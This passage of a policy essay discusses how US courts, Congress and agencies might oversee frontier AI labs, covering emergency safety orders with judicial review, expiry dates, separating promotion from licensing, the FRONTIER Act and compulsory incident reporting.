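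Courts are slow compared with a model release. Judge Rita Lin acted quickly in the Anthropic case, but her main ruling took more than five months. If a court suspended a safety order by mistake, a lab could publish a model's weights before anyone corrected the error. As a compromise, officials could impose a short pause at once, perhaps 30 days, but would need a judge's approval to extend it. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Congress would also have to open export licensing, one of the government's strongest powers over a lab, to ordinary court review.

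Emergency controls can outlast the emergency, as Germany's Depression-era controls on industry did. Expiry dates would prevent this. They would also be useful for AI because a condition written for this year's models may make no sense in two years.

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry. Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Doing the same for AI would mean that the officials who judge a model don't also manage the government's shares in its maker, though the president would still supervise both groups and the Treasury would still collect taxes from the company.

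None of these rules would do much about rivalry with China. If Congress and the president both believe that losing the race is worse than an accident, they can pass a clear, fair and reviewable law requiring every lab to go faster. Safeguards hold a government to its stated aims, but voters still have to care what those aims are. For now, the safety measures with the best chance of lasting are those that a government in a race would want anyway, such as protection against theft and prompt warning of accidents.

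### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for AI rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. A federal minimum would let California go further, but Trump wants "one Federal Standard" in place of state rules. That disagreement could block a bill even if both sides accept the same safety measures.

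Compulsory incident reporting looks easier to agree on. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent accidents on badly built test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggests Congress could require labs to report such failures. The task force already expects these reports, so a law would mainly add a penalty, a definition and perhaps a more neutral recipient than the Pentagon. Reporting would take the labs little time, and Trump could sign the law without conceding anything to China.

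Committees can also act without the president's signature. They can summon officials and executives, demand the unpublished review framework, and attach conditions to the money that pays for government testing. They could start with the auditors' contracts, which the labs are supposed to have signed by the time the new Congress meets.
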